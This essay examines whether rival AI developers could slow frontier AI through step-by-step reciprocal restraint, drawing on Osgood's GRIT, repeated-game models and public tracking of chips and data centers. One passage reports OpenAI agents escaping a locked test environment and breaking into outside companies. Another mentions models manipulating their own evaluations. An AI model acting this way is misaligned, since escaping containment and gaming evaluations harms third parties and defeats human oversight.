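# Visible and hidden inputs to AI progress, and whether rivals can restrain themselves step by step

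## What does step-by-step restraint require each side to see?

Reciprocal restraint is a way for rivals to slow a race without first signing a treaty. Each side limits itself a little, watches whether the other does the same, and takes another step only if it does. The idea comes from the nuclear arms race. Since the summer of 2026, people have asked whether a similar approach could work for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. A small number of companies develop these models, mostly in the United States and China. A company or state might delay a data center, put off training a new model, or stop using its strongest model for its own research if its rivals did something comparable.

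Step-by-step restraint depends on what rivals can see of each other's AI work. Some inputs to AI progress are large and physical, such as chips, data centers and electricity. Others, such as a better training method or a model that a company uses only in-house, leave few traces that an outsider could find. If the hidden inputs drive much of the progress, a rival could keep every promise about the visible ones and still advance quickly.

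The question matters now because the AI companies have raised it themselves. On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It had more than 1,200 signatures a day later, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The employees' reason was that companies and countries face "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration", according to the text Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better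 off if both held back. Over the weekend of September 12, the leaders of several companies, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. Beijing dismissed the calls as "fearmongering" and President Trump showed no interest, according to Leicht and Singer (2026) in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*. Yet later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for warning each other of AI incidents.

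So far that dialogue is about risks, and nobody has used it to limit the pace of development. The White House did not define "incident", as Stan (2026) noted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI), and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned against any drift toward "global governance". On November 10 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the coming Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and that the two sides expected to share methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, public statements still did not make clear who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November,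 but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi met on November 19, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) does not mention a session of the dialogue itself. The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

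### Osgood's scheme

Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, set out the original scheme in his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. He called it graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction, or GRIT. The year before, he told a student disarmament group at Harvard that the great powers already answered each other's every military move, as the Harvard Crimson reported in *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961). He found this hopeful, because they might also answer each other's concessions.

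In the version of GRIT in Osgood's *Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind* (1983), one side begins a round by picking a step small enough that it stays secure even if the rival gives nothing back. It announces the step publicly in advance, presents it as part of a policy of reducing tension, and invites a reply without dictating what the reply should be. It then carries out the step on schedule, regardless of what the rival has promised. The next step can be bigger if the rival makes a genuine reply of suitable size, and otherwise stays about the same size.

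Because of that rule about size, each step depends on observing the one before. Osgood wanted the relative risk to stay roughly constant, with each side exposing itself further only once the other had exposed itself too. If the side that moved first sees no reply, it has no grounds for taking a larger risk, and the steps don't grow. Even sincere restraint therefore gets no response if the rival cannot see it, so Osgood wanted every step to be "as unambiguous and as susceptible to verification as possible". In a passage of the 1962 book that the Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quoted, he compared the two sides to dancers of a sort, moving in steps of their own, "each keeping his eyes on the moves of the other".

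In *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (Belfer Center, 2013), the arms-control scholar Matthew Bunn summarizes Osgood's view that each step must be small and reversible enough to be safe, yet large and indisputable enough to convince the adversary that something has changed. A company that cut its computing by two percent would easily meet the first condition, but a rival would be unlikely to notice.

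Osgood's scheme lets one side answer the other's step with a different kind of step, as long as the intent is the same. A developer that delays a data center could count a rival's decision to let outside inspectors into its laboratory as a reply. Osgood also advised the side that moves first to persist for a considerable time even if it gets no reply. He could give that advice because his first rule preserved the power to retaliate with nuclear weapons, so an unanswered gesture carried little risk.

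AI developers have no such safety margin, so current proposals are stricter. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that holding back makes sense for either country only when it can be confident enough that its rival is holding back too. If only one country's laboratories slow down, that country may give up a strategic advantage. Under Osgood's rules, each side uses what it observes to decide how large its next step should be. Under Wagman's condition, each side also uses those observations to decide whether to take another step at all, so mistaken observations could end an exchange that both sides were honoring.

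Each side's need to see what the other is doing does not shrink as trust builds. Sarah Bidgood, who argues for reviving GRIT between the United States and Russia, cites a warning from the political scientist Nicholas Wheeler that nothing in the scheme ensures that a side that behaved well on small matters will do so on large ones, and that the temptation to cheat grows with each round. Osgood hoped that clear early steps would reduce resistance to verification before the stakes rose. His evidence was weak, consisting mostly of laboratory experiments and a single real-world trial, the exchange between Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1963.

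### What goes into a frontier model

The visible side of AI development is mostly *compute*, the computing power that developers use to make or run AI. Engineers measure it in operations (FLOP, short for floating-point operations) or in numbers of chips. Its physical inputs are chips, data centers and electricity. The chips are specialized processors that perform many simple calculations in parallel, and the American firm Nvidia designs many of the best. Data centers house, connect and cool the chips, and the largest use about as much electricity as a city.

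Developers use compute in two ways. *Training* builds or changes a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its output improves. *Inference* runs a finished model, such as when someone asks a chatbot a question. Many chips can do either job, and a passer-by could not tell which one the chips inside a building were doing.

The other inputs have almost no physical bulk. Algorithms are the methods by which a model learns and runs, and an improvement can amount to a few lines of code. Data is the material a model learns from, such as text, images, computer programs and worked exercises. Talent means the researchers and engineers who find the improvements. *Software progress* is the combined effect of better algorithms and data, and the usual measure is how much less training compute developers need each year to reach the same capability. If a model takes 100 units of compute to train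 this year and an equally capable one takes 25 next year, software progress was fourfold, and it required no additional chips.

The last input is *internal deployment*, a developer's use of its own models inside the company, including models it has not released. It counts as an input because the models now do part of the research. A 2026 report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, divides the skills this research requires into software engineering, where models write the code for experiments and training runs, and "research taste", the ability to decide which experiments are worth trying. The report notes that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI could do all of this research by 2028. One danger it discusses is a widening gap between the models a company uses in-house and those available to the public. A wider gap would also mean that rivals know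 less about what the company has.

A promise to restrain one of these inputs leaves the others free, so the choice of input matters a great deal. The industry has not settled which one a promise should cover. In the September discussion with Singer, Leicht listed several candidates: the capabilities of the models, the allocation of computing power, or the division of resources between serving current models and developing new ones.

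### Three tests of visibility

*Verification* means using any mix of observation, records and inspection to check that a party does what it said it would. Three questions show how hard that is for a given input.

It matters whether each side can observe the other without consent, because either side can withdraw its consent and, in the early rounds of an exchange, no treaty compels access. Arms controllers call this kind of observation, by satellite or through intelligence collection, *national technical means*. IFP recommends that US intelligence agencies develop their own ways of monitoring AI compute without waiting for an agreement.

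The *detection lag* is the time between a breach and the moment the other side learns of it. Whether a lag is tolerable depends on how quickly the breach gives an advantage. A three-month lag matters little if the breach is a building that takes two years to finish, but if a secret project produces a stronger model in three months, the other side learns of the project only when the model already exists.

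Each side needs evidence that distinguishes restraint from its absence. Even clear, timely evidence is useless if it would have looked the same either way. How much an observer learns depends on the probability of seeing the evidence if the other side is holding back, divided by the probability of seeing it if the other side is not. The observer learns nothing if this ratio is one, and learns more the further it is from one.

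The warning signs that Wagman wants the two powers to agree on differ greatly in how visible they would be to a rival. An unusual rise in chip use might be visible from outside. Growth in the share of research that AI does by itself, or a model's attempts to manipulate its own evaluations, would appear first in a company's internal records. Wagman concedes that placing evaluators inside companies solves this problem within a laboratory, but not between strategic rivals.

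### A building site and a research project

If a company promises to halt construction of a data center, a rival can photograph the site from orbit without asking anyone's permission, and can do so again within days or weeks. A working site, with its cranes, trucks and half-finished roofs, looks different from an idle one. To use invented figures, suppose the rival initially thinks the company is equally likely to keep or break its promise. Suppose also that a photograph shows an idle site 90 percent of the time if work has stopped, and 5 percent of the time if it has not. One photograph of an idle site then raises the probability that work has stopped from 50 percent to about 95 percent (0.90 / (0.90 + 0.05)).

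Now suppose the company promises instead to stop a research project on a new training method. The staff still come to the office and the chips still run, whether on that project or another. A rival that looks for signs of secret work will probably find none either way, say 95 times in 100 if the project has ended and 90 if it continues. Finding nothing would then raise its confidence that the project has ended from 50 percent to only 51. The truth may come out later through a departing employee, a published paper or the finished model, but by then the company may already have benefited.

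Even an idle building site is ambiguous evidence of restraint, because crews also stop work when they are waiting for transformers, permits or money. Chip orders are ambiguous too. Bessent said in November that China had placed few orders for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip it can buy under license. Someone who saw only the order book might take that for restraint, but Bessent's explanation was that the Chinese are trying to build up their own chip industry. Osgood's advance notice helps with this problem, because if a site stops work on the date the company named, it is hard to attribute the stoppage to a late delivery. Advance notice doesn't help with a second site that the rival hasn't found.

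Some forms of restraint would fail the third test by design. IFP proposes that, once automated research crosses a danger threshold, companies should have incentives to move staff and compute out of that research and into inference, new applications or safety work. There are good reasons to prefer this to shutting machines down, but because the chips would keep running, a company that complied would look much like one that ignored the threshold when seen from outside.

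In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and broken into at least two outside companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause model training, Axios reported. A competitor deciding whether to pause in response would have had little evidence of OpenAI's pause beyond Altman's word.

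## How much uncertainty can reciprocity survive?

Rivals can restrain themselves without observing each other perfectly. A side that stands to lose a long and valuable arrangement may keep its word even if its rival would probably miss a breach. The rivals need to observe each other better when a breach is more tempting or the arrangement is worth less. How well they need to observe each other also depends on what they want. Both may secretly prefer to cheat, or both may prefer to stop and fear only stopping alone. Game theorists have a standard model for each situation.

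### The chance of getting caught

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two rivals choose in each period, say every three months, whether to hold back or race. Each side earns c per period while both hold back, and a smaller amount, d, while both race. A side that races secretly while the other holds back earns an extra g in that period. Each side values a payoff in the next period at a fraction w of the same payoff now. In each period that one side cheats, the other notices with probability p, and if it does, both sides race from then on.

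A would-be cheater weighs g, which it gets at once, against what it may lose later. If the rival notices, the cheater loses c − d in every following period. Since w + w² + w³ and so on adds up to w/(1 − w), that stream of losses is worth w(c − d)/(1 − w) today. The cheater suffers it only with probability p, so cheating does not pay as long as p times the loss is at least g. Rearranging gives the lowest detection rate that deters:

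p ≥ g(1 − w) / (w(c − d))

Suppose that g is 3 and c − d is 2. If w is 0.9, a rival needs to notice only 17 percent of breaches to deter them. If w is 0.6, it needs to notice all of them. Below 0.6, even a rival that notices every breach cannot deter one.

The value of w reflects both a side's patience and the chance that there will be a next period in which the rival's response still matters. A company or state might expect a lead in AI to become permanent, for instance because the leader's models would speed up its research faster than anyone could follow. It would then have little to fear from exposure, because its rival may be unable to catch up by that time. For a perfectly patient side, a w of 0.6 means a 40 percent chance in each period that the contest is settled for good. Someone who expects the leader to pull away soon should therefore think that reciprocity needs very good observation,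 while someone who expects a long contest in which the lead changes hands can accept much poorer observation.

Late discovery has a similar effect. Suppose the rival is certain to discover the cheating eventually, and w is 0.9. If the cheater has four periods before discovery, it gains 10.3 from cheating and loses 13.1 when cooperation ends, both in present value, so it ends up worse off. With five periods, it gains 12.3 and loses 11.8, so cheating becomes worthwhile.

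*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) works out what such delays mean for a pause in frontier AI between a leading country and a follower six months behind. In Gan's main example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 from an honest pause, 3.2 from a secret advance that the rival fails to answer in time, and 1.0 if the rival finds out in time and the race resumes. A secret advance stops being attractive once the chance of timely discovery reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent. "In time" means before the follower has caught up with the frozen leader. At the start of the pause, catching up would take the follower 12 months.

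The 32 percent threshold is enough to deter a government that calculates its odds correctly and values the outcomes as the model assumes. But a government that overestimates its own secrecy would try a secret advance anyway, and would succeed 68 percent of the time. By Gan's formula, holding the success rate down to 10 percent would take about six times as much monitoring.

Monitoring also has to improve as the pause goes on. Gan assumes that both countries keep adding chips during the pause, with compute doubling every six months, so a secret program that starts later has more compute to use. After a year of honest pausing the follower could catch up in 8.6 months, and after two years in 5.7, even though the visible gap in capability has not changed. The extra monitoring eventually costs more than the pause is worth to either side, which in the main example happens after month 18.9. Halving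 the cost of monitoring would delay this until month 31.8. Even at the start of the pause, a follower with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which at the baseline cost is too much for an agreement to begin.

These dates come from payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, and they also depend on two other assumptions. The first is that every report of cheating is true. The second is that the follower gains a decisive advantage by overtaking the frozen leader, although in the same calibration a leader that stayed frozen for the full 36 months would still reach the most advanced level first after restarting. If only reaching that level first mattered, the follower's secret advance would not give it a decisive advantage.

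Detection also deters only if the other side would respond. Gan's main example uses mild risks, but in the underlying scenario a race has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. At that higher risk, the leader would rather keep waiting than rejoin the race. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it for about the first six months. The leader's threat to rejoin the race becomes credible only after safety research during the pause has made a race more survivable.

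When companies keep models internal, rivals also learn of their progress late. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyzes this delay for two competing firms. Each firm chooses how fast to develop, and if the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both face a growing risk of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. The firms can agree to move only as fast as safety research does, but each sees the other's progress only when the other deploys a model. If the agreed pace is half of full speed and models stay internal for six months, a firm that breaks the agreement by developing at full speed builds a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival sees anything.

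The effect of the delay depends on how dangerous racing is. If the risk is low, a firm gains by racing even when its rival sees it immediately. At intermediate levels of risk, the firms can hold to the agreed pace only if the delay stays below a critical length, because each will hold back only if it can count on a quick response to cheating. If the risk is high enough, each firm keeps to the safe pace whatever the other does, so the delay doesn't matter. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay.

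### False alarms and forgiveness

So far nobody has raised an alarm without cause. Suppose now that in each period there is a 5 percent chance of an alarm even though both sides are honest, and that any alarm ends cooperation. Two things change. An honest side can no longer count on the arrangement lasting, so it has less to lose: with w at 0.9, the future gains from cooperation are worth 13.8 instead of 20. Cheating also adds less to the danger of an alarm, because some of that danger exists anyway. Writing f for the false-alarm rate, the condition becomes:

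p ≥ f + g(1 − w(1 − f)) / (w(c − d))

With the same payoffs as before, the bar at w = 0.9 rises from 17 percent to about 29.

| Weight on the next period (w) | Detection rate needed, no false alarms | Detection rate needed, 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 17% | 29% |
| 0.8 | 38% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 64% | 77% |
| 0.6 | 100% | impossible |

Even where the bar can be met, an honest arrangement lasts only 20 periods on average before a false alarm ends it, or five years if each period is three months.

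An obvious remedy is to punish for a while instead of forever. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel whose members can see the market price but not how much the others sell. The price falls if somebody cheats, but also if demand is weak. The firms keep their output low while the price stays above a certain level. When it drops below that level, they all compete for several periods and then return to cooperation. Nobody in the model cheats, and everybody knows it, but weak demand still sets off price wars. The firms have to go through with them because otherwise cheating would be profitable.

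In the AI example too, shorter punishments preserve more of the value of cooperation but require rivals to detect more breaches. With w at 0.9 and a 5 percent false-alarm rate, permanent punishment requires a detection rate of 29 percent and preserves 69 percent of what cooperation would be worth without false alarms. If the sides race for ten periods after an alarm and then resume cooperation, they keep 77 percent of the value but need to detect 38 percent of breaches. If they race for only five periods, they keep 84 percent but need to detect 53 percent. After a price war, the firms in a cartel can return to their old prices, but AI rivals that have raced would both have stronger models when they resumed restraint.

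When rivals respond to each other move by move, a single error can set off a long series of retaliations. The best-known strategy of this kind is tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other side's last move. If one side mistakes restraint for racing, it retaliates, the other side retaliates for that, and the two take turns punishing each other until another mistake either restores cooperation or leads to continuous racing. In the long run, two tit-for-tat players who sometimes misread each other cooperate only half the time, however rare the misreadings are.

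Jonathan Bendor and Per Molander both studied such errors in the 1980s. Molander's remedy was generosity, or leaving some apparent breaches unanswered. Computer tournaments with random errors support this, since strict tit-for-tat does rather badly in them, while players do well if they cooperate somewhat more than their partners. But a rival that knows how many breaches the other side overlooks can commit that many.

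*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compared generosity with two alternatives, contrition and a strategy called Pavlov. A contrite player that breaks the rules by accident accepts the other side's retaliation without hitting back. A player using Pavlov changes its behavior whenever it scored badly in the last round. Generous tit-for-tat was highly effective against players that had not adapted to errors, but contrite tit-for-tat was even better at quickly restoring cooperation with players that had.

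Contrition would help with only some of the errors that AI rivals could make. Wu and Axelrod looked at mistakes in carrying out a choice. For example, an engineer might start a training run above the agreed limit. The company can find that mistake in its own records, admit it and accept a proportionate response. But if an analyst misreads a satellite photograph, the accused company has nothing to be contrite about and will see the other side's retaliation as the first breach. The rivals need generosity for errors of that kind, or a way to ask each other what happened before they respond.

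George Downs and David Rocke examined this question for arms races in *Tacit Bargaining, Arms Races, and Arms Control* (1990). States bargain tacitly when they try to influence each other through what they build or refrain from building, without negotiating. Each has only an estimate of the other's arsenal and does not know what rule the other follows in responding. A state that reacts to every apparent increase will often react to errors in its own intelligence, while one that waits for an unmistakable increase lets its rival cheat by smaller amounts. Osgood's wish for steps too large to dispute makes sense because a large step is easier to distinguish from these errors.

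A false alarm may do extra damage if it convinces a side that it has fallen behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people playing a simplified AI race took account of their opponent's previous move, as reciprocity requires, but that players who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Volunteers in a game are a poor stand-in for a company's board or a government. Still, the result suggests that a punishment that leaves one side behind could make it less willing to return to restraint.

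### When both would rather stop

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side would cheat if it could be sure of getting away with it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that this may be the wrong description of AI developers. According to the paper, racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities) increases several risks and makes the opponent more likely to race, so it may not serve even the racer's own interest.

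Some industry leaders have described their preferences in much the same way. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause that all his competitors were certain to join, and he said "I think so." Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote the exchange as a sign that each firm would like to slow down, but only if its rivals do.

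Game theorists call this an assurance game. Suppose each side gets 4 if both restrain themselves, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if it restrains itself alone. Neither side gains by racing if the other holds back, but each risks getting 0 if it holds back alone. If a side believes with probability q that its rival will hold back, restraint is worth 4q on average and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), or q + 2. Restraint is better when q is above two-thirds. A side that is only 60 percent confident that its rival will hold back will therefore race, although it would prefer that both stop.

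A rival's visible steps can raise a side's confidence enough to make restraint the better choice. Call a rival sincere if it means to hold back, and suppose a side starts out 50 percent confident that its rival is sincere. The rival then delays a data center. If 95 percent of sincere rivals and 60 percent of insincere ones would do this, confidence rises to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.60), or 61 percent, which is still too low. A second, independent step of the same kind raises it to 71 percent, which is enough.

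The second step has to be independent of the first for this to work. A company that delays one data center because it cannot get transformers will probably delay the next one for the same reason, so the second delay adds little evidence of sincerity. A missed step also changes confidence more than a completed one. Only 5 percent of sincere rivals would fail to take the step, against 40 percent of insincere ones, so a miss would cut confidence in the rival's sincerity from 50 percent to 11 percent. The rival would need nearly five completed steps to restore it. A rival that took the step where nobody was looking would lose just as much trust.

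All of this depends on insincere rivals being less willing than sincere ones to take the step. They are less willing because it slows their progress, and how much it slows them depends on where that progress comes from. Delaying a data center holds back a company that needs it to advance, but a company that advances mainly through better algorithms and the use of its own unreleased models can delay the data center, get credit for restraint, and keep advancing. In the extreme case, the delay doesn't slow progress at all, and insincere rivals take the step as often as sincere ones. Confidence then stays at 50 percent however many steps they take, even if perfect photographs show that the building site is empty.

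In the prisoner's dilemma, hidden inputs make cheating hard to detect. In the assurance game, they also leave each side unable to tell what the other's visible steps mean, which is the most serious threat they pose to step-by-step restraint in that game.

### When seeing more does harm

In several models, more visibility is not always better. In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms develop a technology at full speed until they stop for good, and each learns that the other has stopped only after a random delay. If this news arrives too slowly, both may race forever even though both would prefer to stop. Each firm also believes its rival might be a type that will never stop, whatever it sees.

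The firms can stop together on a common date, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows. Faster news of a stop helps the firm that goes first, because its rival follows sooner. But it can also keep the firms from stopping together, because each is tempted to keep racing briefly until it sees that the other has stopped, and if both do this, neither stops.

Fudenberg and Koh give a numerical example in which racing leads to disaster after one unit of time on average. When each firm thinks there is about an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational, stopping on a common date can work if news of a rival's actions takes more than about 2.3 units to arrive. Stopping first is worthwhile only if the news takes less than about 0.56 units. Between those two delays, the firms never stop. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore make matters worse for rivals with very little trust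 in each other, while a large improvement would help. Osgood's scheme relies on one side stopping first, which faster news encourages.

Another danger comes from learning how strong a rival is. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams trade safety for speed. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model, a team's score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score wins, and the less safety it chose, the more likely a disaster that hits everyone. The model covers cases where teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were surprised to find that the danger rises as teams know more about each other.

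For example, a team that knows it is ahead by a full point can choose complete safety and still not fall behind a rival that has abandoned safety entirely. If it knows it is ahead by only 0.1, the same rival can force it down to a safety level of 0.1, which means a 90 percent chance of disaster. Teams that didn't know how close they were would have less reason to cut safety that far.

In the model of Armstrong and his co-authors, the team with the highest score is certain to win. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) lets luck play a part, varies how decisive a lead is, and reaches a different answer. For example, a lead of half a point might give a 62 percent chance of winning in a race of low decisiveness and a 99 percent chance in a very decisive one. In this model, publishing both states' capabilities makes them compete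 less if they turn out to be far apart, but makes them cut safety drastically to win if they turn out to be close.

The first effect is usually the stronger one. Disaster is less likely when capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own, except when the race is highly decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb as one of their historical cases. The American project favored speed over safety partly because nobody in Washington knew how far Germany had come, and Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

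Highly decisive races are also the ones in which a lead could become permanent, so the two dangers tend to occur together. The side that expects the winner to take everything needs the best observation to deter cheating, but is also the most likely to react badly if it sees that its rival is close behind.

The two race models, however, leave out reciprocity, because states choose their safety level once and have no later round in which to reward restraint or punish cheating. The states learn how capable the rival is, but deterrence depends on learning whether the rival kept its promise. A full count of a rival's chips, for example, would show both whether it had respected a limit and how strong it was. If an inspector reported only that the count was below the limit, the other side would learn what it needs for deterrence but much less about how close the race is.

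## What can a rival see of chips, data centers and power?

Using only public information, researchers already estimate how many AI chips exist, where the largest groups of them are and how much electricity they can use. These estimates are good enough to distinguish a very large data center from a medium-sized one, but most are too imprecise to confirm a small cut.

Much of the public evidence comes from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI. It measures compute in *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same computing power. Nvidia's newer B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s, and the 910C, made by the Chinese company Huawei, counts as about 0.76. Governments have their own satellites and informants, so they can probably make better estimates than Epoch AI.

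### Counting chips as companies sell them

Chip companies seldom say how many AI chips they sell, but those listed on a stock exchange publish their revenue. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales estimates Nvidia's chip sales from its quarterly AI computing revenue. It splits this revenue among chip models using remarks in Nvidia's earnings reports, then divides each model's revenue by its estimated price. Any error in the price therefore causes an error in the count. If the true price is 10 percent lower than the estimate, the true number of chips is about 11 percent higher.

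In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that through October the company had shipped 4 million Hopper-generation chips and 3 million from the newer Blackwell generation outside China. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million and 2.5 million. It was about 8 percent too high for Hopper and 15 percent too low for Blackwell, so its total was nearly right.

Nvidia's chip sales are the easiest to estimate. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database, most 90 percent confidence intervals extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the estimate, and the Amazon figures are the least certain. Among Chinese designers, Cambricon is publicly traded and reported selling 117,436 chips in 2025, so its total needs little guesswork. Huawei makes far more chips, but Epoch AI has to rely on outside analysts to estimate how many. Their estimates of its 2025 output range from 200,000 chips (the US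 Commerce Department) to about 800,000 (the research firm SemiAnalysis), although the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely in China.

Simple mistakes can also cause large errors. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice, adding about 1 million H100-equivalents to its world total, according to its *Changelog*. That was only 5 percent of the total, but nearly as much compute as the world's largest data center has today.

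New chips are easier to count than chips already sold, because so few factories can make them. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, describes a narrow supply chain. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the advanced processors in them, and the processors for most AI chips probably come from two or three plants. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines those plants need, and two or three companies supply most of the chips' high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors at a handful of plants could compare the components going in with the chips coming out. After the sale, the chips spread among buyers, resellers and data centers in many countries, and counting them requires tracing each sale or searching each building.

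Even without inspectors, a rival can see more when there are few suppliers. Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip components compares the world's supply of high-bandwidth memory with the amount that known AI chips would have used. In the last quarter of 2024, the unexplained share of supply rose to about 38 percent, which fits reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling memory before new US export controls.

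The narrow supply chain has not stopped every forbidden sale. Huawei got around US sanctions by buying about $500 million of TSMC's wafers through another company, Sophgo, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*. The US government, the analysis firm TechInsights and others later examined Huawei's 910B and 910C chips and found TSMC's processors in every one, but Huawei already had the chips by then.

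China is also building its own chip supply chain, which is still small, and foreign governments have no inspectors or friendly suppliers there to ask about it. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. As that gap narrows, a larger share of China's compute will come from the factories that outsiders know least about.

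### Chips that go missing after the sale

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has strong reasons to find out where they go, but nobody knows how many have been smuggled in. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total through 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a third of all the compute in China, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

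Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. One starts with the chips that prosecutors and journalists say smugglers diverted, or that owners could not account for, which come to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowers this number to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then divides it by the share of smuggling that comes to light. Nobody knows that share, so Epoch AI assumes it is between 10 and 80 percent, most likely around 25, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The result depends heavily on this assumption, since 200,000 documented chips would imply a total of 250,000 at a detection rate of 80 percent and 2 million at 10 percent.

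The other method multiplies the number of dealers in China's gray market by the number of chips each sells, using evidence such as shop listings. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, with an implied stock of about 100,000 H100s.

The method based on diverted chips gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents, and the one based on dealers gives 700,000. The newsletter ChinaTalk had earlier estimated 452,000. Their agreement is only limited confirmation, because ChinaTalk started from a CNAS figure and Epoch AI also took much of its dealer model from CNAS. Nvidia calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*.

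A single company can greatly change the documented total. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents chips to Chinese customers, had bought at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025. Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request and could find only about 86,000 of them, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. But Nvidia had told US officials that it checked the sites of eight data center operators, and two of them denied having any Megaspeed servers. The 50,000 chips that the audit did not find make up about 40 percent of the compute in Epoch AI's list of alleged cases, though Epoch AI allowed for the possibility that none of them reached China. Even together, Nvidia and the US government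 could not quickly establish where the chips were.

Customs records offer another way to follow shipments, because two countries record each sale. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. She published the comparison in September 2026, more than eight months after the last of those shipments. Criminal cases are also slow. US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro in March 2026, but the shipments that the indictment most clearly traces to China took place in April and May 2025. US officials knew of the suspicions earlier, since the Commerce Department had already put a hold on some shipments, but a rival without access to that information would have waited most of a year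 for the indictment.

### Building sites and power supplies

A data center takes many months to build and cannot be moved. To find one, Epoch AI starts with company announcements, news reports and local records, then looks for the site in satellite images. Free images from the European satellite Sentinel-2 are coarse but frequent enough to show when builders clear the land and put on roofs. Commercial images, in which each pixel covers 30 centimeters or less, show individual fans. Satellite images also showed construction stop when Microsoft paused work on the second phase of its Fairwater data center in Wisconsin in January 2025.

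Epoch AI's *Methodology* for data centers lists three features that together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or a factory: large cooling units on the roof or beside the building, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that SemiAnalysis also tracks sites by satellite but sells its results to companies.

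A rival can learn about a data center's power supply from the equipment on site and from public records. In the United States, a data center with diesel generators normally needs an air-quality permit, and many local governments put the applications online. The applications can show the number and size of the generators, the planned buildings and the owner, sometimes before the site opens. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six sources for the power capacity of each building, with figures from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147. Estimates based on permits can be wrong, because plans change and backup generators do not always cover the full load.

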